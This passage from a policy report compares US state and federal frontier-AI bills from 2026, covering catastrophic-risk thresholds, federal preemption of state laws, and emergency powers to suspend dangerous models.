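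| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; carry out cyberattacks or certain crimes unsupervised; evade control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same figures as SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely related to SB 53, according to Trahan's office | Closely related, on the same account | Enacted in 2026 |
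| FRONTIER Act | Same figures as SB 53 | As SB 53, with cyber weapons added and "expert-level" replaced by "not publicly available" | Introduced in July 2026; revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft | Same figures as SB 53 | Create or release a biological weapon; carry out a cyberattack; evade control | Never introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

The figures for deaths and damage replaced SB 1047's vaguer wording. That bill put no number on "mass casualties", and the last item on its list, other harms of comparable gravity, left room for a disaster nobody had thought of. A company's lawyers can apply the later definition more easily, but an unforeseen kind of catastrophe may fall outside it. New York first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's 50.

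The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons, which closes a gap in California's SB 53. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down hospitals. The criminal is directing the model, so this doesn't count as a model acting without human oversight. SB 53's clause on helping people covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the attack could fall outside California's definition even if it killed hundreds. Under the FRONTIER Act it would count as help with a cyber weapon, provided the help was not publicly available.

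Little suggests that anyone chose 50 because of evidence about AI. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said in the statement Mowshowitz quoted that the company took its threshold directly from California law. Aspen Digital warned about this kind of copying. Cimino added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz replied that the figures were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher.

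Most of the more demanding state bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the ones that became law were more modest and mirrored existing industry practice. The three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington. The EU's Code of Practice instead uses a compulsory list of four risks, with no minimum death toll.

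The FRONTIER Act would also let a Commerce Department official raise its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation, but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it. Anthropic (2026) had proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its June policy framework, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

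### Which state laws would lapse

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have preempted a great deal of state AI law. They released it as a discussion draft for comment in early June. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support the bill.

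The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the laws Trahan's office expected to lapse included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. Neither has much to do with catastrophe. Her office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper also thought the clause could override all three (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

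Critics objected that Congress would take away state powers over harms it had not addressed itself. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions or deepfakes, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. This was partly fair, because a state could still have punished an employer for using a biased program but might not have been able to make the developer test it first. Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

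The FRONTIER Act dropped the general ban on state laws about AI development. Its clause covers duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how they manage those risks, and reporting safety incidents. The bill also has four carve-outs, which are exemptions for particular subjects. States could keep:

- general laws that do not single out AI developers;
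- laws on how people and companies use or deploy AI, including consumer, civil-rights and privacy laws, so long as they put no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models;
- laws that protect children from AI;
- rules on state governments' own use of AI.

California's law on training data would probably stay in force under this version, because the bill overrides rules about disclosing a model's training only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. The bill would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Trahan's summary lists as targets. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

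The July clause in the FRONTIER Act goes further in one respect, because its ban has no end date. The June ban would have ended after three years.

The federal definition of catastrophic risk now protects some state laws because it doesn't cover what they regulate. If Congress expanded it to include 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations, the largest companies would have to plan for such deaths, but states could no longer make developers disclose how they assess that danger, except to protect children. People who care most about everyday harms therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow federal definition, at least while states do more about those harms than Congress does.

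The wording of the clause on incident reporting, however, is not limited to catastrophes or frontier models. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives the failure of a safeguard as an example. Suppose a state required chatbot developers to report each time their suicide safeguards failed. The carve-out for children would protect the law when the user was a teenager, but a company could argue that federal law overrode it when the user was an adult. The state could point to the clause's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", but a court might not agree.

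Developers just below the computing threshold fall into a larger gap. The ban on state rules protects every company that builds an AI model, but only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations have federal duties. A developer that used slightly less would have no duties under the bill, and no state could make it disclose its catastrophic risks. Each time the Commerce Department raised the threshold, the gap would include more companies. Congress could easily close it by limiting the ban to developers with federal duties.

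Even the word "new" could cause a dispute. The bill overrides state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors clearly mean to include laws that states have already passed, but a state could argue that an obligation in force since January 2026 isn't new.

### Uniform rules or state laws

Obernolte argues that a single national standard would give developers clear rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological and nuclear weapons, and much of that knowledge is secret. Cimino points out that Congress already overrides state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He also gives a political reason, that some members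 of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation.

The complaint about a patchwork is weakest for the laws the FRONTIER Act would override. California's and New York's definitions are nearly the same, and Trahan's office calls all three state laws closely related, so a company that complies with one has already done much of the work of complying with the others. The complaint could become stronger if several states demanded different audits of the same model, which would place a real burden on companies. Hashim wrote in October that tougher state laws were imminent, but many people who worry about catastrophe want the tougher laws.

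Supporters of state laws reply that states acted while Congress did not, and that a weak federal law would leave nothing to fall back on. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) asked for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed, and for the government to set binding standards instead of letting companies write their own. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction, and Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, which mostly work on everyday harms. But the letter was mainly about catastrophe. It called safety rules for children's chatbots important but left them out of its minimum demands.

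A catastrophe would cross state borders, which is a reason for a federal law but not for preempting stricter state laws. An epidemic that began in a state with no AI rules would soon reach its neighbours, so the neighbours need a national minimum. They are not harmed if California demands more than that minimum. The case for stopping California has to rest on the cost to developers or the risk that a state will get its rules wrong.

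The main issue is therefore how strong the federal law is. The FRONTIER Act does more than require transparency. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Giving up three fairly modest state laws in return is defensible. It would seem less defensible if the administration chose not to use these powers, because states could enforce the federal rules but not write stronger ones on the same subjects.

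The definition would also limit federal officials. Under the bill, they and the president could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through a suspension order. An official who wanted to avoid the bill's hearings and deadlines might therefore have a reason to describe the danger as less than catastrophic.

### Anthropic's draft and the backlash

In June Anthropic proposed federal rules against four catastrophic risks, which Quartz (2026) lists as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model only over the first three, and only if the danger was imminent, according to Politico. Hashim says the draft addresses automated AI research elsewhere.

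Critics objected more to what would happen once a model met the definition than to the definition itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

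The evaluators were another weak point. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department, and the company they examined could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

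The draft's preemption clause resembled the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it covered public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Hashim found one important addition, which would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government would gain such a power, but it would be hard to use.

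Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted preemption to be narrow, and only in return for a very strong federal standard. He accepted that the wording needed work, and a revised version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He conceded less on blocking models. He compared the procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety and chemical hazards, and argued that the power to halt a model was large enough to need safeguards against abuse. He also said the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did.

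Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse after the government's action against its newest models in June. But its draft guards against abuse at the wrong stage, with a court hearing before an order. That gives a dangerous model more time to do damage, whereas a prompt hearing afterwards would protect the company at the cost of some lost sales. The FRONTIER Act puts the hearing after the order. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the department would have to decide within another 30 and bear the burden of justifying its order. Mowshowitz also wanted the model taken down before the argument was held, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

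### The House plans of November 2026

Two competing House plans appeared on 19 November. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text would follow, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act.

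Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The two plans differ most on state laws. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, even though her party's leaders have pushed hardest for preemption.

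With a federal floor, the definition of catastrophe would matter much less, because states could still regulate any harm it covered. The definition would still determine what federal law required of companies, but legislators could debate whether 60 suicides belong in it without worrying that including them would weaken state laws on chatbots.

Semafor reported that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill in the Senate in September. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the final text covered only those threats, it would apply to the pathogen case but not to a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face.

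None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and Beyer said its sponsors were seeking advice on the wording. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
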